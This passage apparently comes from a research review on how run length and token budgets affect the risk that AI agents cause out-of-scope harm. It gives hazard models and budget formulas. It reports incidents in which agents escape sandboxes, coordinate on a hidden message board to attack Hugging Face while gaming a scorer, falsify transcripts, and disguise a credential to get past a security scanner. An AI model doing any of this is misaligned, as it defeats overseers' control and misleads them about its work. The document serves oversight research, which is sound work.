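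Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per human hour, and half are hard, with a constant 20% chance. Over the first hour, the average chance of failure is 10.5%. By the tenth hour, the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks, so the runs that haven't failed are mainly on easy ones, and their average chance of failure in the next hour is 3%. The hazard seems to have fallen by more than two thirds, even though no task has become easier. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

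Zhao shows that if an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth. A curve that flat is equally compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, and more tasks or more accurate human completion times would not show which is right.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard, the agent's risk of failing at each moment, is constant or rises during a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs at a six-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run at a 12-hour task succeeds, because the agent has 12 hours in which to fail either way. This holds even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the hazard rises during a task, the two six-hour runs will both succeed more often than the 12-hour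 run succeeds.

METR has such repeated runs, and they suggest a rising hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. A constant hazard would have made it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 1.6, well above the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found from single runs.

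That conclusion also depends on the first two hours of a 12-hour task being no harder than a two-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this in four experiments with two openly available models. The task was artificial, so that a program could check each step. Zhao asked the models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared their accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was longer. The longer versions also had longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to be the largest cause.

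An agent may fail at long tasks because they are harder from the start, not because its performance declines during the run. METR's data cannot rule this out, since they record only whether each run succeeded in the end. Testing it would require checking whether the work was still correct at fixed points during runs on comparable tasks. An overseer who already pauses runs for review could record this. Until someone collects that data, hours of apparently successful work are no evidence that the next hour is safer or riskier than the first.

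### From a horizon to a budget

A horizon mainly helps an overseer decide which tasks are worth running. Suppose a task is worth the number of hours it would take a human, but only if the agent completes it. With a 12-hour horizon and a constant hazard, a 12-hour task yields an average of six hours of finished work per run. A 24-hour task also yields six, because the agent completes it only a quarter of the time, and a 48-hour task yields three. The yield peaks at about 17 hours, or 1.4 times the horizon. Under the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, it peaks at about 34 hours. Under METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, it has no peak, but that result depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest task METR has tested.

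Beyond the peak, a budget big enough for the whole task mostly goes to failed runs, and the operator would do better to divide the work. Longer projects are easier to divide. The Planned Obsolescence post observes that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split, while a month-long software project usually has parts that different people can build. A long harmful project can usually be divided too, so its length alone may not prevent agents from completing it.

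To turn a horizon into a clock limit, the operator also needs to know the agent's speed. If the agent usually takes a quarter of the human time, a task that takes a human 12 hours needs a budget of three hours, plus some margin for slow runs. Extending the budget to 12 hours would probably not raise the success rate much, because METR's agents already had ample budgets when they failed half the time. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, each with plenty of time and tokens, so it doesn't show how often the agent would finish the same task with half the budget. To find that out, the operator has to try several budgets on similar work.

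A horizon doesn't measure when harm becomes likely. The hazard in Ord's model is the chance of failing at the task, and most failures may be harmless, as when the tests still don't pass and somebody closes the session. An agent can also succeed and do harm along the way, as GPT-5.6 Sol might have done if the hidden files it opened had belonged to a customer. Two agents with the same 12-hour horizon could differ a hundredfold in how often they delete something they shouldn't.

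## Whether longer runs do more harm

How much risk of an out-of-scope effect a longer run adds depends on how the hazard changes as the run goes on. If the hazard stays constant, doubling a short run roughly doubles the risk. If it rises, a shorter budget removes the most dangerous hours, which come last. If it falls quickly, a long run may be hardly riskier than a short one.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that an agent will eventually break a safety rule unless the hazard, its chance of breaking the rule at each opportunity, shrinks fast enough. Only moments when the agent could break the rule count as opportunities, not every turn. A violation is eventually certain if the hazard stays at 1%, or if it starts at 1% and drops to a half, a third and then a quarter of that at the following opportunities, and so on. After 100 opportunities, the risk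 of a violation is 63% with the constant hazard and about 5% with the shrinking one, which leads to a risk of only about 13% after a million. If the hazard halves each time, the total risk never reaches 2%. Overseers therefore need evidence from real agents, not just the proof, to judge whether a 200-step run is much worse than a 100-step run.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from other systems, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through a shared service that supplied them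 with software packages, reached the internet and found exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its production systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board that agents had improvised inside the package service, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

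The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could have completed as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They soon worked out how to generate correct answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had no such safeguard, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of scope.

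The first of these runs started on the evening of 7 July, and the attack began early on 11 July, more than three days later. A two-day limit would have ended the earliest runs before then, but it would probably not have ended the project. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board quickly joined the attack. The board also preserved earlier work. About ten hours after starting the board, the founding agent handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others. Clearing the board between runs would not have been enough either, because OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July and agents had built new ones by 8 July.

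There is some evidence that ending runs limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the runs ended them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before the company locked the remaining agents out. The agents had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer by then, so the cut-off may not have been the only reason activity fell.

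Budgets also affected whom the agents recruited. Some long-running agents recruited agents with little budget left to take part in experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. An agent near its limit has less to lose, so its last steps before the budget runs out are not necessarily safe.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in a previous ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI noticed the July activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Once the agents could run their own programs on one Hugging Face machine, they had taken less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines, so even a daily review could have come too late.

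METR's counts are estimates. Its three investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out having missed others. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications, in which the agent had made the record show a command or result different from the real one.

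### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one, since (0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The hazard at each step need not have been 47 times as high, because an agent with an impossible task can't finish it and so runs for longer. With a constant hazard of 0.1% per step, an agent that succeeds after 20 steps has a 2% risk, and one that keeps trying for 1,000 steps has a 63% risk, which is 32 times as high. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the 47-fold difference comes from extra steps and how much from agents turning to worse methods when the proper ones fail, but its description suggests that both happened.

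Operators can set impossible tasks by accident. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete using files on the internet that it could not access. After searching at length for another way, the agent tried to break out through the package service. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later a different agent, also missing a file, used the service to leave a note asking others for it. By 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

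Experiments confirm that agents often carry on when they should stop. Bouke cites FeasiGen, a test that removes a tool the task requires. On 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly continued between 23.5% and 73.9% of the time. In HopRefusalBench, which tests whether agents know when to stop searching for an answer, agents reversed between 20.4% and 67.3% of their initially correct refusals after searching further, depending on the model. These extra steps turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one, although the only harm was a bad answer.

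An overseer usually can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible, but the length of a run is a clue. Suppose that 5% of tasks are impossible and that agents finish 95% of the others within 100 steps. Slightly more than half of the runs still going at step 100 are on impossible tasks. If runs on impossible tasks are the dangerous ones, the average hazard among the remaining runs rises steeply, even if no individual agent becomes more dangerous. This is a good reason to set the first limit a little above the length of a normal successful run and to look at any run that reaches it.

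### More attempts

Persistence can cause harm on a feasible task too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI asked it to take part in a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on the public website GitHub. The sandbox blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results.

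In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the credential it was using and tried again. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further, added a monitor that can pause a session, and then restored limited access. The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

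A limit on the whole run would be a clumsy way to prevent the upload, since the legitimate work also takes a long time. A limit on how long the agent may continue after its environment blocks an action would be more precise. Ten minutes would probably have been enough for the model to report that it could not post to GitHub, but not enough for it to find the weakness.

The ExploitGym tests come closer to measuring how risk grows with effort. OpenAI ran the agents at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many tokens the model spends. By Bouke's reading of OpenAI's chart, almost no agents used the message board at the three lowest of the seven settings, and the share then rose to about 7% at the highest. Since OpenAI chose the settings, hard tasks taking longer can't fully explain the increase.

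However, the effort setting changes more than the number of attempts. A model at high effort may think of different plans, and an agent that runs longer has more time to find a board where other agents are posting suggestions. The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined it. The curve might have been much flatter if each agent had worked alone.

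*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the same software repairs at different effort settings. At low effort, the model read the saved change containing the correct repair on 15.9% of tasks, and at a much higher setting it did so on 75.0%. If each step had the same chance of finding that change, the increase would take eight times as many steps. Reading the answer harmed nobody, but an agent that explores this thoroughly is also more likely to find a password left in a file. The study also found that higher effort often led agents to check their work more, which could prevent some accidents.

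### Forgotten instructions

On a long run, an agent may also receive an instruction long before it needs to apply it. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them within their limits for longer.

Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios involving things such as email, files and money. In one, the user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. They then talk about harmless, unrelated things, and later the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup. Each scenario had four versions, with either a short or a long conversation in between, and with or without the user repeating the rule at the end.

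OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs in three of the four versions. In the fourth, a long conversation without a reminder, it did so in 12.4% of runs, and four other large models broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7%. GPT-5.5's rate therefore rose only when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule.

The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens over 56 to 160 turns, and the model still had access to the full text, including the rule. An agent's run can be hundreds of times as long, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rate would keep rising. The experiment also tested a return to an old task after other conversation, rather than steady work on one task.

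Reminders restrict an agent less than shorter runs do. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, broke the rule in 31.1% of the long conversations without a reminder. Shen and colleagues added a system that stores safety rules and shows the model the relevant ones again when a task resumes, and the rate dropped to 4.3%. With a further check on each action before it took effect, the rate was 1.9%, and GPT-5.5 had no violations.

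### Instructions lost in compression

In a longer run, the rule may disappear. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The summary can describe the goal and progress well but still leave out what the agent must not do.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied the consequences in simulated workplaces. Their first experiment had 1,200 runs, with five models and six kinds of work. In half of the runs, the harness replaced the history with a summary that left out the relevant limits. In half of each group, the agent had the means to take a forbidden action. There was always a permitted way to do the job. The table shows how often agents took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation. Each figure is based on 300 runs.

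| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the history | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

In ten further kinds of work, agents without the limits violated them in 62% of 250 runs. With the limits restored and everything else unchanged, agents violated them in none of another 250. For four of these kinds of work, Ying and colleagues also tested a summary that kept the limits, and the rate was zero, compared with 87% for the summary without them. In one scenario, the agent had to prepare to restore an older version of a company's software and then wait for the release manager's approval. When the summary omitted the approval requirement, the agent went ahead with the restoration in every run.

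The same experiment tested pressure, such as an approaching deadline. A tight budget might also put an agent under pressure. Pressure mattered much less. It raised the rate of unauthorised effects from 14.5% to 17.7% across all conditions, and from 49.3% to 60.7% where the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible.

The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so these percentages show what agents do after losing a rule, not how often they lose one. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that summaries tend to keep general safety norms and drop the milder rules specific to one workplace, which safety benchmarks rarely test. A stronger model helps only if it also writes summaries that keep the rules.

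The remedy in *Governance Decay* is to store the rules separately, where the harness doesn't compress them. This works for written rules, but not for those an agent would have to infer. It can also fail if an attacker plants recent text that appears to come from the operator.

When compression causes the harm, risk jumps each time the harness writes a new summary, rather than growing smoothly with the length of the run. If each summary had a 10% chance of dropping a rule for good, the rule would be gone in 41% of runs after five summaries. Protecting the rules from compression removes this danger without shortening the run. Ending every run before the first summary would also remove it, but would rule out most long tasks.

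### More computation and harder actions

The other mechanisms make an agent more likely to attempt something harmful, but computation also affects whether the attempt succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by giving models hacking tasks with different token budgets. Success on its narrow tasks rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of these tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million.

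AISI also ran seven models through two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the attack needed no special skill to get this improvement.

On a given set of tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 1 million to 2 million tokens helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. Cutting a budget from 100 million tokens to 80 million would therefore lose only about a tenth of the improvement gained by raising it from 10 million to 100 million. To make a dangerous project too hard for an agent, an overseer has to cut the budget by a large factor or rely on another method.

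The right factor also changes with each new model. On the corporate network, models given 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. A cap that prevented an older model from completing an attack may not stop its successor.

Published measurements can understate an agent's ability if the tests used smaller budgets than the operator allows. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their time horizons in hacking, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. An operator who allows 100 million tokens should expect the agent to manage harder tasks than that horizon suggests.

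AISI told the models to attack in all of these tests, so the results show what an agent could do with a given amount of computation, not whether it would hack during ordinary work. A larger budget is most dangerous when something else, such as an impossible task, gives the agent a reason to hack.

### The study that found no difference

Bouke describes a study that seems to contradict the ExploitGym results. The study compared agents at low and maximal reasoning effort, using an analysis fixed in advance. In 840 runs, it found no unauthorised tool call at either level.

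The two results are compatible because the agents worked under different conditions. In the 840 runs, the tasks were feasible and the harness blocked the prohibited tools, whereas many ExploitGym tasks were impossible and the sandbox had a way out. If the harness blocks every attempt, the hazard in Bouke's model is zero however often the agent tries. The 840 runs did include more probing of the rules at maximal effort, in every condition tested. Bouke interprets this as a rise in attempts that a count of successful violations leaves out.

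This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would run the same agents at several budgets, on possible and impossible tasks, with and without a way out. The study's 840 runs without a violation also don't rule out a small risk. If the true rate were 0.36% per run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 840 runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 36 violations on average.

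Other results also suggest that the conditions of a run matter more than its length. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If the risk is small and the hazard rate is constant, a budget would have to be cut to about a hundredth of its length to have the same effect.

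Sometimes an agent stops because of what it has learned during the run. Bouke's audit includes three intrusions by Google's Gemini, which stopped each time after recognising that it had reached a real organisation instead of a simulated target. An Anthropic research model did the same. These agents had already overstepped, but more time did not lead them to go further. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort an impossible task, but the abort command was misconfigured and failed. The harness kept the run going while the model tried to give up seven more times.

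### What incident reports leave out

Companies write incident reports after something goes wrong, so the reports leave out most runs in which nothing happened. This makes long runs look more dangerous than they are. If 1,000 runs of one hour and 1,000 runs of 100 hours all had a hazard of 0.1% per hour, the short runs would produce about one incident and the long ones about 95. Someone who read all 96 reports might conclude that agents become dangerous after many hours, although the hundredth hour was no riskier than the first.

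Bouke also found that none of the 22 incident reports in the audit recorded how many out-of-scope attempts the agent made before one succeeded, or how many the environment blocked. A report can therefore look the same whether the agent succeeded on its first attempt or its thousandth. The first case calls for tighter permissions, whereas a limit on attempts might have prevented the second.

The 22 incidents also don't represent ordinary use. Only one occurred in a deployed product, and most of the others occurred in evaluations or internal tests, where developers may remove safeguards on purpose. Thirteen of the reports state that the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help, and five don't mention stopping. Only six describe tasks that the agent could not have completed within its limits, so even the link between impossible tasks and harm is based on a minority of the cases.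 Another nine don't make clear whether the task was possible.

Experiments could fill these gaps because they also record the runs that end safely, but most have used runs that are too short. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists six earlier safety benchmarks built from recorded agent runs, which average between 1.5 and 6.9 tool calls. Its own runs average 49, but it tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in a finished run, not how often agents behave unsafely. Among the experiments that Bouke reviewed on agents crossing boundaries, only one reported how the rate of crossings changed with the token budget, and none reported it attempt by attempt. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the hazard at step 200 with the hazard at step 20, which is the figure an overseer would most like to have.

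## Calculating how large a budget to allow

An overseer who has no measured hazard for each step can assume a constant one and use the formula from Bouke's model to calculate the budget that keeps the risk acceptable. The overseer can then check how much that budget changes if the assumption is wrong.

### The chance of harm within a budget

At each step, a run that is still going can end in one of four ways. The agent completes its task with probability *s*, stops safely with probability *g*, or causes an out-of-scope effect with probability *e*, or a monitor ends the run with probability *d*. The run therefore ends at that step with probability *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d* and continues with probability 1 − *h*.

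The harmful hazard *e* is the chance of an out-of-scope attempt, *a*, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, *b*. If an agent makes such an attempt in one step out of 500, and one in ten attempts succeeds, then *e* = 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

For the effect to happen at step 3, the run has to continue through steps 1 and 2 and then cause it, which has a probability of (1 − *h*)² × *e*. Adding up these probabilities for every step in a budget of *K* steps gives a geometric series, and its sum is

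chance of an out-of-scope effect within *K* steps = (*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*)

Here *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are harmful, and the other factor is the chance that the run ends within *K* steps. That chance can't exceed 1, so the risk can't exceed *e*/*h*, however large the budget.

If the overseer tolerates a risk of ε, solving for *K* gives

largest budget = ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

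If ε is at least *e*/*h*, even an unlimited run stays within the tolerance, and the risk gives no reason for a limit.

### Three tasks with the same hazard

Suppose *e* is 0.0002, no monitor is running, and the overseer tolerates a risk of 0.5%. The table compares a feasible task with two impossible ones, for which *s* is zero.

| Task | *s* | *g* | Largest budget | Risk at 200 steps | Risk with no limit |
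|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0.02 | 0.005 | 38 steps | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Impossible, agent may stop | 0 | 0.005 | 26 steps | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Impossible, agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 25 steps | 3.9% | 100% |

For the feasible task, *h* is 0.0252 and ε*h*/*e* is 0.63. The largest budget is ln 0.37 / ln 0.9748, or 38.96, which rounds down to 38.

The three budgets are close together because so few steps leave little time for the other endings to occur. The risk is never more than *K* × *e*, whatever the other hazards are, so ε/*e* (25 here) is a safe quick estimate of the budget that requires knowing only one hazard. But a small budget makes the agent less likely to finish. On the feasible task, it has a 49% chance of finishing within 38 steps and a 79% chance within 200.

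Removing the 200-step limit would add almost no risk on the feasible task, because nearly every run has ended by then. A limit matters most on tasks that the agent can neither finish nor stop attempting.

Overseers usually face a mixture of possible and impossible tasks. If one task in ten is impossible and the agent never gives up on those, raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 steps increases the share of completed tasks from 71.0% to 71.4% and the average risk per run from 1.1% to 2.5%.

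The assumed *g* of 0.005 per step is plausible. At that rate, an agent stops safely in 62% of impossible runs within 200 steps. This is within the range for the nine models in the FeasiGen test from *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), though that test used different turn limits.

The assumed *e* may be far too low for some work. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 web-security tasks that an agent could complete only by crossing a stated boundary, with a budget of 100 tool calls. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in 13% to 66% of runs. Assuming that every run used all 100 calls, which gives the lowest estimate, the hazard was about 0.14% to 1.1% per call, at least seven times the 0.02% in the example. At those rates, a tolerance of 0.5% would allow three calls with the best model and none with the worst. The rates include failed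 attempts, and every task was designed to be impossible within the boundary, so ordinary work should be much safer. But the results show that a step limit can offer little protection when an agent is strongly tempted to cross a boundary.

### A smaller budget or a smaller hazard

An overseer who finds the risk at 200 steps too high could halve the budget or halve *e*. These are the results:

| Task | 200 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps, half the hazard |
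|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0.79% | 0.73% | 0.40% |
| Impossible, agent may stop | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Impossible, agent never stops | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

On the feasible task, halving the budget barely reduces the risk and lowers the completion rate from 79% to 73%. Halving the hazard cuts the risk almost in half without reducing the amount of work completed, and brings the risk below the 0.5% tolerance for a run of any length. The two measures are equally effective only when the agent never stops.

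Halving *a*, for example with better instructions, has the same effect in the formula as halving *b* with tighter permissions. Permissions are usually easier for an operator to change. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. Ying and colleagues call an action unsafe if the agent can carry it out but is not authorized to, so no unsafe actions remain if the agent's permissions match its authority exactly.

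An agent's environment can affect risk far more than any plausible change in its budget. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in ordinary environments and in versions with added hazards. Agents wrote across a boundary in 0.5% of ordinary runs and in 24.5% of runs with a boundary hazard. Fewer than 1% of runs reached the 70-step cap, so a somewhat lower cap would have ended very few. Reducing the risk through the budget alone would have required a cap low enough to stop agents in the middle of normal work.

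However, tighter permissions can increase risk if they also block something the task requires. For example, if a restriction halves *e* but makes the task impossible, the risk at 200 steps rises from 0.8% to 2.0% for an agent that never gives up. An operator who tightens permissions should therefore also give the agent an easy way to stop and report what it needs.

### Making a safe stop more likely

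In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect such an exit can have. They added faults, such as a read-only source folder, to software repairs that agents could otherwise complete. Six of the twelve kinds of fault required outside help. Agents facing these had a budget of 80 steps, and after an average of 7.5 steps they had seen enough to know they were stuck. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs exhausted the budget.

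When the agents also had a tool for handing the problem to a person, and instructions to use it, the extra calls fell to 17.5 and exhaustion to 6.7%. The share of runs in which an agent made an unsafe request after that point, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. That share fell by more than four fifths, while the extra calls fell by a little over half, so the tool probably did more than shorten the runs. It may have made each remaining call safer, or mainly cut off the late calls, which could have been the riskiest.

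Agents can also give up too soon. In ten runs, an agent with the tool handed over a fault that would have cleared after another try. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The Qwen3-Coder models rarely changed their behaviour when they had the tool, so an operator can't assume that providing it will change what an agent does.

A monitor can reduce the risk from an agent that won't stop by itself. On the impossible task with no safe stopping, a monitor with a 2% chance per step of ending the run would cut the risk at 200 steps from 3.9% to 1.0%. A monitor that only records what happens would leave *d* at zero and the risk unchanged.

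### Many runs

Operators usually run an agent more than once. If 100 independent runs each have a 0.5% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. To keep that chance at 0.5% for the whole group, the risk of each run would have to be about 0.005%. No step budget can achieve this, because a single step in the example already carries more risk than that. If *e* fell to a hundredth of its value, each run could have 25 steps again.

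The 39% figure requires the runs to be independent, which Bouke treats as a separate assumption. Agents that never communicate may still share a model, a faulty permission or a difficult task. If the runs are dependent, the chance of at least one harmful effect could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. At the lower end, the runs all go wrong together, so the operator usually has no incidents but one time in 200 has 100 at once. In every case, the average is half a harmful run per hundred.

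There is good evidence that agents fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gave pairs of agents the same assignment and recorded when each broke a hard requirement. Even when the two models came from different vendors and neither saw the other's work, the odds that one failed were about 18 times as high if the other had failed. When one agent instead passed its work to a second running the same model, the odds were 784 times as high, though the second may have inherited some of the first one's mistakes.

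#### When agents share what they find

For the impossible task with no safe stopping, 100 communicating agents with 25 steps each have the same 39% risk as a single agent with 2,500 steps. But for the feasible task, 100 separate runs of 38 steps have a 39% risk, whereas one run of 3,800 steps has a 0.8% risk because it ends as soon as the agent finishes. When many agents work on the same task, an operator can get much of this benefit by stopping all of them once one succeeds.

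Sharing also changes the hazards. Although a shared solution helps every agent finish sooner, a shared way past a barrier makes every agent's attempts more likely to succeed. In the example with *a* = 0.002 and *b* = 0.1, suppose one agent finds a method that always works and posts it when the other 99 have 20 steps left. The hazard rises tenfold to 0.002, and on average about four of the 99 will cause an effect before their budgets run out, compared with 0.4 without sharing. Agents that read the method may also become more willing to try it, as seems to have happened on the message board before the Hugging Face attack.

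Bouke regards the comparison with one large budget as a hypothesis to test, not a rule. Testing it would require comparing groups of agents that share a channel with groups that don't, using the same total number of steps. Until that is done, an overseer would be unwise to rely on the 39% figure for agents that can communicate.

### If the hazards change during a run

The formula assumes that the hazards are the same at every step, but Chen and colleagues' results contradict this. On the tasks that required outside help, every unsafe request they detected came after the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, likewise describes evidence that ordinary failures cluster at particular stages of a run.

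Suppose an agent on an impossible task poses no risk for eight steps and then a 0.1% risk at each later step. An overseer who tolerates a total risk of 0.5% can allow 13 steps. An overseer who averaged the risk over 80-step runs would calculate a constant risk of 0.09% per step and allow only five. One who tested the agent for only eight steps would find no risk and might set no limit, so runs too short for anything to go wrong are a poor basis for a long budget.

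If an overseer has a hazard for each step, Bouke's general formula multiplies each hazard by the chance that the run has lasted until that step, then adds up the results. The largest budget is the last step at which the total is within the tolerance. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model of this kind, with a separate baseline for each step, but for a different event.

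Bounds are useful when the pattern is unknown. Shen and colleagues show that if an agent's chance of breaking a rule is at least *x* at each of *n* opportunities, whatever has happened before, the total risk is at least 1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*. The opportunities don't have to be independent. To guarantee safety, an overseer needs an upper bound instead. If the hazard at each step never exceeds a known ceiling, the risk over *K* steps is at most *K* times that ceiling. With the 0.1% ceiling in the previous example, five steps would be safe wherever in the run the danger lay.

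#### If the hazards depend on the budget

A larger budget or a longer assignment may change how the agent behaves from the start. In one of Zhao's comparisons of shorter and longer tasks, a model that had made no mistake so far went wrong on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. These were arithmetic errors, not harmful acts, and the comparison varied the length of the assignment rather than the budget. Still, the result is a reason not to size the budget for long assignments using a hazard measured on short ones.

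An agent that knows its limit might also hurry or take more risks. Bouke found that 90 of 102 safety evaluations didn't state whether the agent knew its budget, which makes it hard to apply their results to a different budget. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of the cap from the effect of knowing about it, by keeping the cap fixed and varying only whether the agent knows. An overseer who changes a budget substantially should treat the old hazard as a guess until new runs are available to check it.

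#### If some harms are worse than others

The model counts every out-of-scope effect as one event. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own yes-or-no score, which ignores how many violations occur, how serious they are and whether anyone can reverse them. Reading one forbidden page and deleting a customer's records both count as crossing the boundary.

Setting a separate tolerance for severe harm can change the budget. Suppose the total hazard is 0.0002, of which 0.00001 is the chance of deleting a customer database. The overseer tolerates a 0.5% risk of any effect but only a 0.01% risk of a deletion. If nothing else can end the run, the first tolerance allows 25 steps and the second allows ten, so the rarer harm sets the limit. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would probably be better than limiting the run to ten steps.

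*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a budget for risk instead of steps, giving weight to rare but severe outcomes. Before each step, the system compares the step's estimated risk with the remaining budget. If the estimate is lower, the agent may proceed. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and the run ends. If the estimate is higher, the system rejects the action, returns to the earlier state and has the agent choose a different action. The system keeps a running total of risk, whereas the check that Bilal and colleagues propose considers one change at a time. It could therefore allow hundreds of harmless steps but very few dangerous ones. However, it is hard to estimate the risk of events so rare that the operator may never have seen one.

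### What too small a budget costs

A budget that is too small ends some runs that would have succeeded. The loss may be modest if most failures have other causes. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), coding agents attempted tasks on websites in 1,500 runs, each limited to 50 steps. Of the 633 runs that failed, 92 had reached the limit, so removing it could have prevented failure in at most about 6% of all runs.

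In *Agent in a Bottle*, 21 of 60 runs exhausted their budget of 5 million tokens. When rerun without the limit, some of those agents did substantially better and others didn't. Another agent delivered a partial file and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left. An operator who sees poor results should check how the runs ended before raising the limit.

#### Restarting

An operator can try to recover the lost work by starting again. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give the chance that this succeeds. Let *F*(*c*) be the chance that a fresh run finishes within *c* steps. If the total budget covers *q* attempts of *c* steps each, with *r* steps left over for a last attempt, then

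chance of success = 1 − (1 − *F*(*c*))^*q* × (1 − *F*(*r*))

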